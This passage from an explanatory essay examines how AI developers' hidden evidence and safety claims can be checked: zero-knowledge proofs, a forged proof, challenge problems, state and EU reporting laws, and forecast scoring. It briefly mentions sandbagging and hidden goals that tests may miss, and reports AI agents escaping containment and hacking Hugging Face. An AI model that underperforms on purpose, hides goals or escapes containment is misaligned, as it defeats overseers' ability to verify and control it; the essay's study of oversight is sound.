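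Google's proof covered one subroutine of the attack, point addition, which accounts for most of the computation. The company wrote a public program that took a secret circuit as its input. The program published the circuit's hash, ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs and confirmed that every answer was right. It also confirmed that the circuit stayed within stated limits on qubits (the quantum computer's memory units) and Toffoli gates (operations that largely determine the running time).

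The proof shows that a circuit with more than 1% wrong answers would have had almost no chance of passing, since 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ is about 1 in 2¹³⁰. It does not show that the circuit is right for every input. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit's own data, so Google could not choose easy ones. But each altered circuit would get new inputs, so a cheat could keep altering a bad circuit until one version happened to pass. Babbush and colleagues therefore needed the chance of passing to be very small. The proof gives much weaker assurance about small error rates, because about one version in 8,000 would pass with a 0.1% error rate. That is acceptable here because the attack still works if the circuit is occasionally wrong.

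Google proved and published limits for two circuits. Its estimates for the whole attack are much larger, and journalists can easily confuse them with the proven limits.

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| One point addition (proved) | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates |
| Whole attack (estimated) | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

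The attack needs 28 point additions, each with 196,608 extra gates for looking up values in a table. For the version with fewer qubits:

(2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 81 million

This is within the published limit of 90 million. The proof does not cover this step, but the step uses standard methods that other specialists can check.

The most alarming estimate, that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes, depends on several further assumptions. Babbush and colleagues assumed a machine with up to 500,000 physical qubits, an error rate of one in a thousand and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. They also assumed that the attacker had done half the calculation in advance. Nobody has built such a machine, and the proof provides no evidence that anyone can.

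### The forged proof and the open reconstruction

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a circuit needing 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have been a very large improvement on Google's result. Google's original software accepted the proof as valid, although Trail of Bits had no such circuit. The company had exploited mistakes in the program that checked the circuits.

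Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues noted the repair in a revised version of their paper. The hidden circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. The cryptography had worked as intended, but it proved only that Google's program had accepted a secret input. The program could accept inputs it should have rejected, so for those two weeks the proof was much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

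Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust. Readers have to trust programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of a scientist's opinion. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published its checking program. An AI developer that publishes a proof should therefore always publish its checking program too, and give outsiders time to attack it.

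About two months after Google withheld its circuits, a French researcher published comparable ones. Craig Gidney, one of the Google paper's authors, congratulated him on June 1. The researcher's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), describes circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released his code so that anyone could test the design.

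Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, wrote that he had originally wanted to publish openly and that the proof was a compromise. Four months before announcing the result, Google had published a multiplication technique that revealed the main idea, and he had not expected the secret to last the year. He thought such proofs would usually fail for other reasons too. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney concluded that the benefits were "negligible" and that researchers should publish openly.

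His argument is convincing for quantum attacks on encryption, because replacing the encryption will take years and two months of secrecy hardly helps, but less so for a software flaw that maintainers can fix in 30 days. It also applies mainly to claims that something dangerous is possible, because a proof that a model failed a test of a dangerous capability would help an attacker much less.

### Challenge problems and machine-checked mathematics

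A developer can also demonstrate an ability by solving a public problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Starting in 1991, RSA Laboratories published large numbers for people to split into their prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, without learning how the solver found them. Someone else must set the problem, because a developer could easily multiply two primes and then pretend to have factored the result. Breaking a test key made by an outsider could similarly support a claim of unpublished cryptographic discoveries, like those behind the official warnings of December 2026.

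Google's announcement led to a public contest. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe in *ECDSA.Fail* how more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to design a point-addition circuit that used fewer resources. Only entries that passed an automatic checker counted. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By July 26, the contestants had cut the score from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, less than half the 2.99 billion implied by Google's limits.

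Long and colleagues warn that the comparison is inexact because the two tasks differ slightly. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) adds that Google proved only upper limits on resource use, so its hidden circuits may use less than the published figures, and a reader of the proof can't tell whether they do. The contest circuits are open to inspection, so their resource use is not in doubt.

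Mathematics especially suits this kind of demonstration. A developer can publish a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step, while keeping the model secret. In July 2024, Google DeepMind published Lean proofs by its AlphaProof system for three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Readers could confirm the proofs without access to AlphaProof, but they still had to check that each formal statement matched the original problem.

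A correct proof does not show how much help or time the model had. DeepMind disclosed that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and that some solutions took up to three days, far longer than human contestants get. A developer that publishes a solved problem should therefore also state how many problems the model attempted, how long it ran and what people contributed.

### Proving a hidden model's test score

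Zero-knowledge proofs could also support the test scores in a system card. The developer would commit to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and then prove that a model with those weights got a stated score on a fixed set of questions. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated such proofs for models with private weights. The questions can stay secret too if an outside evaluator commits to them first.

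The main obstacle is computing time. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could generate a proof of one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, where an ordinary pass takes seconds at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, a test of 1,000 questions would take 250 hours, or about ten days on one machine. Today's leading models are much larger and often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. But the group at Anthropic that reports software flaws published an update on "provable inference" in November 2026, so the 2024 figures are probably out of date.

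Developers can use less computation by running the test on a secure chip that signs the result. Readers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

Even a flawless proof of a score would not rule out contamination, sandbagging or poor elicitation. If a second AI model graded the answers, the proof would have to cover that model too. The developer could also release a different model from the one it tested. To rule this out, it would have to prove that a random sample of its answers to real users came from the weights it tested.

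### Safety claims that resist proof

All of these methods need a statement that a computer or an independent expert can check against something fixed. "This model scored 31% on these 400 questions" can be checked this way, but "this model does not meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon" cannot. The second claim depends on how people behave with the model, and a program cannot rerun a study of human volunteers from a hash. It also depends on whether a harmless practice task resembles the real one and how much help counts as meaningful.

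Claims that something is absent are even harder to prove. No number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard can't fail. A developer could prove in zero knowledge that 10,000 stored attack prompts all failed against a particular model, which would be useful, but a different prompt might still work. Proving that a model has no hidden goals is harder again, because researchers don't yet agree on a test that would settle the question, even with full access to the model.

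Cryptography cannot show that a developer has disclosed every test it ran. The developer can only make future omissions easier to notice, by registering each important test before it starts, as medical researchers do with drug trials. The test plan would state what result would change the developer's conclusion. The developer would publish a padded hash of the plan and promise to open the plan by a fixed date. If the plan is too hazardous to publish, a reviewer with access could open it instead. Outsiders would then know how many registered tests had no reported result, and the developer could not move its danger threshold after seeing the score.

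## Reports to regulators and governments

A law can force a developer to disclose a test it would prefer to hide, which cryptography cannot do. Lawmakers who want to inform the public without revealing hazardous details usually require two reports, a fuller one submitted to an authority in confidence and a reduced one made public.

The authority can question the developer and compare the full report with the summary. The public sees only the summary, so it benefits from the full report only if the authority would object to a misleading summary. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a summary is misleading. If the authority reads every full report, and would publicly object to half of the misleading summaries and none of the fair ones, its silence lowers that chance to about 11%. If it reads only one report in ten, its silence lowers the chance only to about 19%.

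The arrangements in force or about to start in December 2026 differ a good deal in what they give each reader.

| | The authority receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of the risk from models that a company uses internally, and incident reports | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, from January 2027 | Disclosure filings and incident reports | Detailed risk-management documents |
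| European Union | A full report on each of the riskiest models | A summary, where it would help to assess or reduce the risk |
| US federal government | Early access to some models, if the developer agrees | No required report that anyone has made public |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in a system card.

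The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

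A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years.

This rule is sensible but has a large gap. Because the Act requires only summaries, a developer can leave out an awkward result instead of redacting it. The developer then has no redaction to describe and no duty under this rule to keep the original. The omission might still make the summary misleading, which the Act forbids, but someone would have to discover it first. The Act also gives no state agency a standing right to read redacted material, so the attorney general would have to get it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

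California's confidential channel covers models that a company uses internally, including unreleased ones. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements late in the bill's progress. Martinez, in the American University Business Law Review, points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, so the state should receive these summaries unredacted. However, the Act does not require developers to send the full assessments, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

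Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most parts of the definition require actual harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

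From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. The report could show no incidents even in a year with an event like the Hugging Face hack, which would not have counted as one. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the Act as a first step that trusts companies to disclose their evidence while the state develops the means to check it.

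### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, though she said it lacked specificity, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments align it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must publish their risk-management documents, file disclosures with the state, and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

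The most promising difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such general power. That office can adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it cannot specify how a developer should word a risk assessment. New York's office might be able to do that without new legislation. Illinois has also passed a similar law, so developers have a reason to write one report that satisfies the strictest state.

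### The EU's Model Report

The European Union has the fullest version of the two-document arrangement. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts such a model on the European market. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still show the European Commission that they comply with the law by other means.

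The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to release the model, give the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company ran and scored each relevant test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the results compare with those of people and earlier versions of the model. The company includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples may be enough to show that a test was badly designed, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

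Companies must deliver the report without redactions, unless their own country's national security laws require them. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could in principle make a company leave something important out of the report it gives the AI Office.

The public version contains much less detail. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the Code does not require them to mark or justify each removal, so European readers may know less than Californian readers about what is missing, although the European regulator knows far more.

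Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

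### The federal framework that nobody outside has read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a federal review of powerful models before their release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency runs to measure hacking ability. The agency's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that none of this creates a mandatory licence.

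Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, so Anthropic shut them down for everyone until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

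The White House finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would learn the details.

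Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

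Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the index of withheld records that came with the October 30 refusal. The government withheld 30 records, or 60 pages, in full. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a seven-page draft from May of the executive order. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages that name the partners cleared for early access. The stated grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of legal advice.

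The government has good reason to hide its benchmarks and the scores that trigger a review, since a developer could train a model to stay just below those scores. It has much less reason to hide the timetable, the legal basis and the general procedure, which would not help anyone attack a computer. Without these, outsiders learn very little when a reviewed model reaches the market, because the government may have found nothing worrying or may have found a problem and chosen not to use its export powers. The published parts of the order also concern hacking, so passing the review would not show that a model is safe in biology.

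The index still describes secret material better than most developers do. It gives each record's type, date and length and the legal ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy had asked for the terms on which companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, and readers can see that the index lists no such record. An AI developer could publish the same kind of list for its withheld tests, which would be a good way to meet SB 53's duty to describe redactions.

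### What a penalty adds to a claim

SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so it presumably covers interviews and blog posts. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere statement isn't exempt if the developer had no good grounds for it.

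The financial penalty is small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a false statement has a one in ten chance of leading to the full penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, which at the same odds is an expected fine of €30 million. But the European fine applies to misleading information given to a regulator that asked for it, so the public benefits only if the regulator then corrects the company's summary.

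Penalties can still make a claim without evidence more informative. The developer in the earlier example would announce a safety claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its announcement raises an outsider's confidence from 20% to 50%. If the risk of a lawsuit halves the false announcements, that confidence rises to 67%. If lawyers also halve the true announcements, it falls back to 50%, and the public hears half as many announcements as it would without the penalties.

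A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that companies will find it safest to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. Companies could well do this in interviews, but it is harder in a system card because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Developers can, however, choose vague words. Anthropic's description of misalignment risk as "low rather than very low" would be very hard to prove false, because the company attached no number or period to it. To do so, an attorney general would need something like an internal estimate that no reasonable person would call low. A claim that 300 attempts to break a safeguard all failed could be checked against the test records. "We found no evidence" falls between the two, because it may be literally true of a company that barely looked. A court would then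 have to decide whether it was misleading.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Courts might read SB 53 the same way, but nobody knows yet. If they do, a developer that calls a risk "low" will be at less legal risk if it also describes the evidence, and an outsider will have more reason to believe it.

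### Who can report a false statement

Penalties deter violations only if someone might discover them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act, made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

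Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The amendments removed contractors from the bill, which matters because developers often hire outsiders to run their most sensitive tests. Employees the law doesn't cover can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The chance that someone reports a false claim depends heavily on how many legally protected people know the truth. Suppose 20 employees know that a published claim is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that rises to 64%. If a contractor ran the test and only five protected employees know the result, the chance drops to 23%. Real employees share fears and loyalties, so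 their decisions aren't independent and these figures are probably too high.

An employee's report to the attorney general is exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the yearly report on such cases will contain only anonymised totals. Protecting employees who report therefore helps readers of a system card mainly by making the company fear exposure. That fear is greatest when the company makes a specific claim. Any employee who knows of another study could contradict "We ran no other studies of this question", but almost no one could contradict "we tested the model extensively".

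### Requiring likelihoods without getting boilerplate

The EU already asks AI companies for much of what intelligence analysts supply. Signatories of the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and explain their uncertainties and their assumptions about how people will use the model. But they may express the estimate in numbers, in words or as a position on a risk matrix, so a company can still call a risk "low" without giving a number. The Code also doesn't require them to state their confidence separately. The AI Office could fill both gaps by asking each company what it means by its terms and how far new evidence could change its estimate.

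In the United States, such a rule would most likely come from New York's new office, while California would probably need new legislation. Either state could face a constitutional objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial matters. A developer could argue that its estimate of the odds of a catastrophe is also an opinion on a controversial matter. Test counts, model versions and dates are more clearly factual, so a state would have a stronger legal position if it required a source summary first. A federal rule is unlikely for now. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September the vice president praised working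 with AI companies rather than regulating them.

The practical objection is that if developers can be sued for sounding too confident, they may attach "moderate confidence" and a page of warnings to everything. American companies have had to list their main risks in annual reports since 2005, and many of the lists are long and generic. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to discourage this by requiring a short summary whenever the list runs over 15 pages.

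A disclosure rule can still produce useful lists. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors used the information. In 2016, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found that share prices reacted more strongly when companies described their risks more specifically, with names, places and amounts. Most of the value is therefore in the details that lawyers would prefer to leave out.

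A regulator should ask for details that a company cannot copy from its last report, such as how many attempts it made, on which version and when, and what result would have changed its conclusion. The answers to these questions differ each time. If a form asks only for a confidence level, many companies will answer "moderate". The regulator could also promise not to punish a company for an honest estimate that turns out wrong, if the company kept a record of how it made the estimate. SB 53's good-faith exception already comes close to this.

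### A consistency test for the two versions

Even a regulator that cannot dictate the wording of a risk report can insist on a fair summary of it. The test is that the public version must not sound more certain than the private one, a standard that the 2002 white paper on Iraq would have failed. Someone who can read both versions would apply it like this:

1. Match each public claim with the passage it summarises.
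2. Where both give a range, check that the public range contains the private one and that its midpoint is no more favourable to the company.
3. Check that the public confidence level is no higher, and that the most important caveat and any dissent are still there, in general terms if the details are hazardous.
4. Rewrite any claim that fails.

Suppose the private report gives a 10–30% chance that a safeguard will fail within a year. A public figure of 10–20% fails the test because it leaves out the worse half of the range. A figure of 0–30% includes the whole range but also fails, because it lowers the midpoint from 20% to 15%. A figure of 5–40% passes because it does not make the safeguard look better, and secrecy may justify the wider range. The word "unlikely" cannot be tested until the company says what range it covers.

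Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would have needed a correction, because the public version said AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2, while the private version treated a factor of 2 or more as plausible. Writing "about 2, and possibly more" would have avoided the problem without revealing any of the evidence.

A line-by-line comparison would miss some differences in tone, so the company could also test the two versions on readers. It could ask 20 employees with access to the full report to estimate the chance of a serious failure after reading the public version, and again after reading the full version. If their average estimate rises from, for example, 8% to 14%, the public version is too reassuring. The gap could be larger for ordinary readers, because employees already know more than the public does.

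The AI Office could start applying the test now, since it receives the full Model Reports and can read the public summaries. California does not receive the full version of a developer's public report, so someone else would have to apply the test there, possibly the independent verification organisations that the state recognised in 2026 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). SB 53 already gives the test some legal force, because a developer that has kept an original plainly less certain than what it published will struggle to argue that the public statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

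A company that expects the comparison could cheat by making the private report sound more confident too. Whoever makes the comparison should therefore sometimes also check the specialists' drafts and the test records, and ask the people who wrote them whether the private report still matches what they found.

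## Scoring claims after the fact

Comparing the public and private versions of a risk report shows whether they agree, but both could be wrong. An outsider can sometimes test a developer's claims by recording them and later checking them against what happened. This often doesn't require access to the withheld evidence, and over enough claims it shows how much to trust the developer's next one.

### Calibration and the Brier score

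Calibration is how closely the probabilities a developer gives its claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. If a developer gives each of 50 claims a 90% chance, about 45 should turn out to be true. A handful of claims isn't enough to judge calibration. Suppose only 70% of an overconfident developer's "90%" claims turn out to be true. With ten claims, it has a 15% chance of getting nine or more right and looking well calibrated. With 50 claims, it has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 45 or more right.

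A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false.

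Suppose a developer gives a 90% chance that a new safeguard will survive a month of outside attacks, a 60% chance that its next model will score below human experts on a virology test, and a 10% chance that outside testers will catch the model deliberately underperforming. The safeguard survives, the model beats the experts, and the testers catch nothing. The developer's score is:

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.127

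Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) uses another common version that runs from 0 to 2, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check which version each used.

The Brier score also discourages both exaggeration and hedging. A developer that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

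### What makes a claim scorable

A scorable claim has a defined event, a date, a probability, and someone entitled to judge the outcome. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, show how much work this can take. They give an invented passage, typical of real intelligence reports, in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one group in a country might confront another group's militia. They make it scorable by asking whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, with at least 10 dead on each side, before January 1, 2014. A major news source must confirm it.

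This precision can make a correct warning count as wrong. If the groups killed 90 people a week for a year, the answer would be no, even though the analysts' warning would have been right.

Intelligence agencies that tried to score their reports without such definitions struggled to do so. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions in 1951. It counted 25 as correct, three as wrong and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that equivocal wording had sometimes given the committee a wide margin of error. The tally also omitted the committee's worst failures. The committee had not foreseen the Berlin blockade of 1948 or North Korea's attack in 1950, so there were no forecasts of them to mark wrong. The CIA began similar studies in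 1955. Abbot Smith, a senior analyst, tried to calculate an overall success rate but wrote that "it proved to be impossible".

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the most encouraging evidence. It scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports but left the numbers out of the finished ones. Experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. The mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always stated the overall frequency of events. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, and their forecasts would have been better calibrated if they had said 90% whenever they said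 75%.

The choice of forecasts probably makes this result look better than it is. Mandel and Barnes scored 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. They excluded conditional forecasts and explanations of past or current events. They also excluded 801 unconditional forecasts: 372 that used only vague words such as "could", 381 with ambiguous outcomes, and 48 for other reasons. If all 801 had scored 0.25, the average would have risen to about 0.135, which is still much better than guessing. But the study doesn't cover judgments about the present, such as the mistaken belief that Iraq already had chemical weapons. Most claims in a system card are judgments of this kind.

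In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that the Canadian questions were easy. Analysts got almost perfect scores on more than half of them, and 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. The experts had also rated each question's difficulty after the outcome was known, when many things look obvious. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same Canadian researchers, again found good calibration and too much caution, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. But the researchers could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts in the follow-up.

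American results look worse, though the measurement is less reliable. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them on a prediction market, where analysts from across the agencies bet points on the answers. Because the reports gave likelihoods in words, five experienced analysts read them and inferred a probability for each question. The average unsquared gap between probability and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. By the five analysts' reading, the reports gave 24 events a probability of around 70%, but only a third of them happened.

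However, the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their readings differed by 50 percentage points or more. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. Their readings of the reports tended to follow their own opinions. The comparison therefore gives only weak support to prediction markets, but it is good evidence that the accuracy of a report without numbers is hard to score afterwards.

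The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran between 2011 and 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* how their team beat four other university teams every year. They studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. Accuracy improved when they trained people in probability, put them in teams and grouped the best forecasters together. It also improved when they combined forecasts using a formula that gave more weight to people who had good records or put in more effort. This formula did up to 60% better than a simple average of forecasts from a control group.

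Individuals' performance was also surprisingly consistent in the two years of the tournament that *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers, when 743 people made over 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. A developer could therefore use its staff's past scores to decide whose risk estimates deserve most weight. It should record their exact numbers, even if it publishes only a range, because Mellers and colleagues found that rounding the best forecasters' answers to the nearest ten points made them significantly less accurate.

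Tournament organisers choose questions that will have clear answers within a reasonable time, so tournament results can't show how well anyone forecasts slow or ill-defined dangers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how accurate they are even on clear questions.

### Grades for tradecraft

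US intelligence agencies grade their reports mainly on how well analysts followed the rules. Each year, ODNI's evaluators mark a random sample of reports from 0 to 3 on the tradecraft standards in ICD 203. One of those standards is accuracy, but Riehle notes that the evaluators normally skip it because it is so hard to determine.

The grades are useful only if different people would grade the same report similarly. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* by having students grade reports on invented problems. In the first experiment, 41 untrained students scored 0.294 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. In the second, 36 other students scored 0.612 after practising together for 45 minutes, and their grades were also closer to those of experts. But the uncertainty range for the trained students' score ran from below zero to 0.89. The second experiment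 also used the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first, and agreement on those would probably have improved somewhat without training.

In a larger test with firmer results, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (*Better Together*, 2019) had 15 trained raters each mark 64 reports. Agreement was poor for a single rater (0.366), but rose to 0.608 for averages of three raters and 0.897 for averages of all 15. ODNI has two evaluators agree on each grade and a third check it, so its grades may be fairly consistent.

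Neither study tested whether reports with better grades are more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues mention the historian Richard Immerman's claim that a few studies had found such a link, but had no access to those studies. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the agencies adopted their standards without systematic testing, and that some current practices could be making analysis worse.

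Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project as Marcoci, makes several criticisms of ODNI's rating scale. Tired raters may tick boxes, rewarding a report for having a section on assumptions without asking whether they are the right ones. Some standards overlap, since a logical argument usually has to consider alternatives. There is also no good way to total the marks. Eight of the nine standards are worth up to 3 points each, so if the marks are added, a report with terrible logic could still get 21 out of 24. Multiplying them would fix this, but then a report without a chart could score zero. The accuracy standard is worth no points, because its three levels describe only how clearly the analyst stated a judgment.

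AI developers should expect any checklist for system cards to have the same limits. It can show that a developer described its tests properly, but confirming the developer's conclusions requires later events or better tests.

### Developers' past claims

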